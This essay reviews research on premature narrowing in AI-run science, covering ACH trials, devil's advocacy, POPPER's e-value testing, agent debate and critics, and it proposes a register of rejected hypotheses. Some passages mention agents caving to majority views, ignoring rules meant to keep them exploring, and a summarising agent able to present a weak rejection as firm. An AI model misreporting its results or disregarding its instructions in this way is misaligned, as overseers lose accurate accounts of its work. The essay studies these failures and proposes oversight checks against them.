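Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. In the ACH group, 36% picked the right tribe as their first choice, compared with 33% of the control group. Only 12% of the ACH group took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the control group, probably because ACH gives no guidance on how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it in practice rather than as Heuer designed it.

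Because the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, the trial can't show whether ACH helps people think of one they have missed. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to reopening a question. Its 24 participants received evidence in stages, and later evidence supported a hypothesis that the early evidence counted against. ACH reduced bias towards the first hypothesis among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts. ACH did not seem to make participants more willing to switch hypotheses.

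A statistical correction helped more than the training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 analysts. This reduced the error by 61%. But averaging random answers brought a similar gain, so much of the improvement came from cancelling out noise.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option because someone assigned them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her designs, in which participants discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments were in fact preprogrammed. One of these people argued for a much higher payment. Some participants believed this was the person's true opinion, while others believed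 the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases, so only the label could affect how participants responded.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that a devil's advocate in an earlier study mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth and her colleagues then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. This was true even when the advocate agreed with the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to weaken dissent.

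Assigned dissent can still be better than none. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates a plan against a counterplan based on opposing assumptions, whereas a devil's advocate only criticises the plan. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either technique made better recommendations than their average member did alone, but groups that sought consensus did not.

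The evidence is mixed on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. In Schweiger and Sandberg's study, only dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than the group's best member did. These experiments tested groups making new decisions, which may be easier to influence than decisions already made.

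Dissent may help partly because dissenters know different things. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, groups in which every member preferred a different option made better use of facts that only some members knew, and reached better decisions, than groups in which a minority disagreed with the majority. A laboratory could imitate this by starting its agents with different evidence, instead of giving them all the same evidence and telling one to disagree.

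More effort might also make assigned dissent more convincing. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing the case against buying it. She considers this close to authentic dissent, but one firm's example does not establish that the extra effort helps.

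### Trying to refute a hypothesis

An agent can also test a hypothesis instead of arguing about it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER for this purpose. One agent works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is right and designs a test of it. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

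e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

It then multiplies the e-values together and, to limit false positives to 5%, accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 20 (1/0.05). In the published example, which fits κ = 0.5, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal.

| Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
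| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does the activity of the genes rise and fall together across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the interleukin-2 pathway? | No result | – |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with differences in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

If the agents had run out of budget after the second test, they would have left the hypothesis unvalidated, with a product of 2.67. But testing can mathematically stop and resume at any point, so a later agent could continue from 2.67 without weakening the guarantee against false positives, as long as it chose the next test without looking at the data that the test would use. The product is therefore useful to store with a hypothesis that agents have set aside.

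The guarantee requires that when the hypothesised effect doesn't exist, none of the individual tests has an effect to find. The second test may break this rule because ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, so their activity could rise and fall together across tissues even if neither regulated the other. POPPER has a language model check each test for relevance, which reduces such mistakes but can't rule them out.

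POPPER's guarantee also doesn't cover dropping a true hypothesis, the error that matters most for premature narrowing. POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, so the guarantee only protects against accepting a false hypothesis. A low product of e-values may just mean that the tests were weak.

Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled false positives across six fields and matched nine biostatisticians and computational biologists at validating hypotheses, in about a tenth of the time. Alignment researchers could use it to test whether a model gives in more often when it is unsure, but not easily to test whether the flip rate is a good measure of sycophancy, because no experiment gives a p-value for that.

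### Debate among agents

Several agents can also propose answers and criticise one another's. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Liang and colleagues, who gave agents instructions ranging from "must agree" to a requirement to disagree on every point. Agents did best with a fairly high level of disagreement, but not the highest.

A debate that ends in agreement may hide an alternative. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Some agents gave up their answer when all the others disagreed. In all four models tested, the researchers could still detect the original middle step (here, Spain) in the internal activations of agents that had given in, even after hiding their earlier answers. The agents may have worked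 out the step again from the question, so this doesn't prove that they privately kept their view. Still, five agents that state the same answer may agree less than they appear to. A pipeline can avoid losing the minority answer by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others' replies.

Assigning an agent to defend an unpopular hypothesis may not work well either. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models analysed political statements in assigned roles. A single contradicting fact could make a model abandon the role of charitable advocate, while models told to be critical kept to their role more reliably. A rejected hypothesis needs a charitable advocate, but that advocate would nearly always face at least one contradicting fact, the failed test that led agents to reject the hypothesis.

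### Do critics change the conclusion or the wording?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), which reports all five of its complete runs. In each run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote candidate research questions and sent its top five to another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for criticism. Astra made 21 to 26 criticisms per run. In every run, they led Sol to change what it compared or how it measured it, but they never changed which question it chose.

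The rules partly explain this. They barred the agent from accepting or rejecting a question on the basis of the critic's ranking, or because the critic had proposed a new topic. The agent also decided which criticisms to adopt. A critic with more power might have had more effect.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect during development. When the instructions restricted the field to computer science, one run repeated seven candidate questions from the previous run, though it could not see them. Fujimura then removed the restriction and suggested looking for societal problems. Fourteen of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a laboratory that wants to reopen a framing may do better by rewriting the agents' instructions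 than by adding a critic.

Agents reviewing their own work can fail to question its premise. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 took its thesis from a source paper. Its self-review identified one causal link as an inference and called for more data on it, but did not address whether the whole argument merely echoed the source. The work received full marks. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a failure.

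In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, outside criticism did not solve the problem of premature narrowing. Agents responded to negative reviews mostly with caveats, and they ignored rules meant to keep them exploring. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a direction after five.

Critics can improve the substance of an answer when the question is fixed. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested agents on open-ended questions about biological data. A critic at the end of the analysis raised GPT-OSS-120B's scores, especially on its weakest answers, and clearly improved 16 of them. With Qwen3-235B, it improved only seven and made some of the stronger answers worse. A critic that always finds fault can therefore make an agent drop a good idea.

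The timing of criticism may matter for the same reason. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) switches its automated reviewer off while agents explore a dataset and on when they test a specific hypothesis. This seems sensible, since early ideas are easy to criticise, but it also means nobody challenges the choice of which hypotheses to test.

### A register of rejected hypotheses

If critics seldom bring back an old idea on their own, a pipeline could make reopening part of its routine. It could keep a register with an entry for each hypothesis that agents drop. For the sycophantic model, an entry might look like this:

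| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model gives in because it is unsure of its answer |
| Reason for rejection | Training it to judge its own confidence left the flip rate at 38% in one run |
| Assumption behind the rejection | A model this small can learn to judge its confidence |
| Event that reopens it | The team moves to a larger model or finds a better measure of confidence |
| Protected budget | Three runs that agents can't spend on anything else |

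The assumption behind a rejection is the most important field, because later researchers can use it to judge when the rejection stops being valid. Interpretability researchers returned to single neurons in this way, when better tools changed what a test could detect. The reopening event should be specific enough for a program to recognise, because a condition like "if new evidence appears" would reopen either every hypothesis or none.

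Most parts of the register have precedents. Clinical researchers must register their hypotheses before a trial, and Bisht and colleagues propose a machine-readable repository where AI systems would do the same before every simulation or automated experiment. Registering would take agents far less work than it takes people, because they could do it with a single automated request. The repository would also preserve failed attempts, as journals that publish negative results do. Ding and colleagues note that the earlier "Robot Scientist" systems, which studied yeast genetics, kept machine-readable records of their hypotheses and where each came from. Fujimura's agents kept logs that they could add to but not delete from, and these included plans recorded before the experiments.

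These precedents make past decisions easier to inspect, but they don't require anyone to act on what they find. The reopening events and the protected budget would add that requirement. No one has directly tested the combination, so it is unknown whether it would recover enough good hypotheses to justify the computing time.

Part of the budget should go to entries picked at random, because agents may have recorded the wrong assumption or missed the right one. These retests would also measure how often a pipeline drops good hypotheses. If 40 random retests revived no hypotheses, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of its rejected hypotheses would pass such a retest. If a retest detected a good hypothesis only half the time, up to about 14% could be good.

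Agents that read a long register of failures before each experiment may become more cautious, so it is probably better to keep the register out of their working context and let a scheduler start the retests. Software should probably enforce the budget, since some analysts skipped steps of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and some agents cut their exploration short.

### Who can reopen a question

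The agent that ran an experiment has the most information about its settings, so it is best placed to write the entry. But if the same agent also writes the final summary, it can present a weak rejection as a firm one or leave the hypothesis out, so it should not be able to keep the entry closed.

A program can handle the clearest cases, such as a replaced metric, and can check that each hypothesis in the agents' original plans appears in either the results or the register. For less clear cases, a reviewer from another model family could nominate entries without the first agent's consent. According to Ding and colleagues, reviewer agents usually come from the same family as the agents they review. Using a different family is a modest improvement, since models from different companies often have similar ideas.

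Fujimura's reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study from the records and checked that plans came before results. It found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the research agent then fixed them. Fujimura also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that logs and code are far more effective than the final paper for detecting misused metrics and selectively reported results.

People can't read all the logs, but they can check whether the stated reason for a rejection matches what happened in the run. If each check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can check 20 randomly chosen rejections in five hours. If one rejection in ten has a misstated reason, that sample has an 88% chance of including at least one.

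Such checks can't find a hypothesis that no agent ever wrote down. A laboratory could therefore reserve some of the protected runs for outside researchers who disagree with the project's framing, and let them choose the experiments. These researchers would bring their own evidence and believe what they argued, so their dissent would be closer to the sincere dissent in Nemeth's experiments than that of an agent told to disagree.
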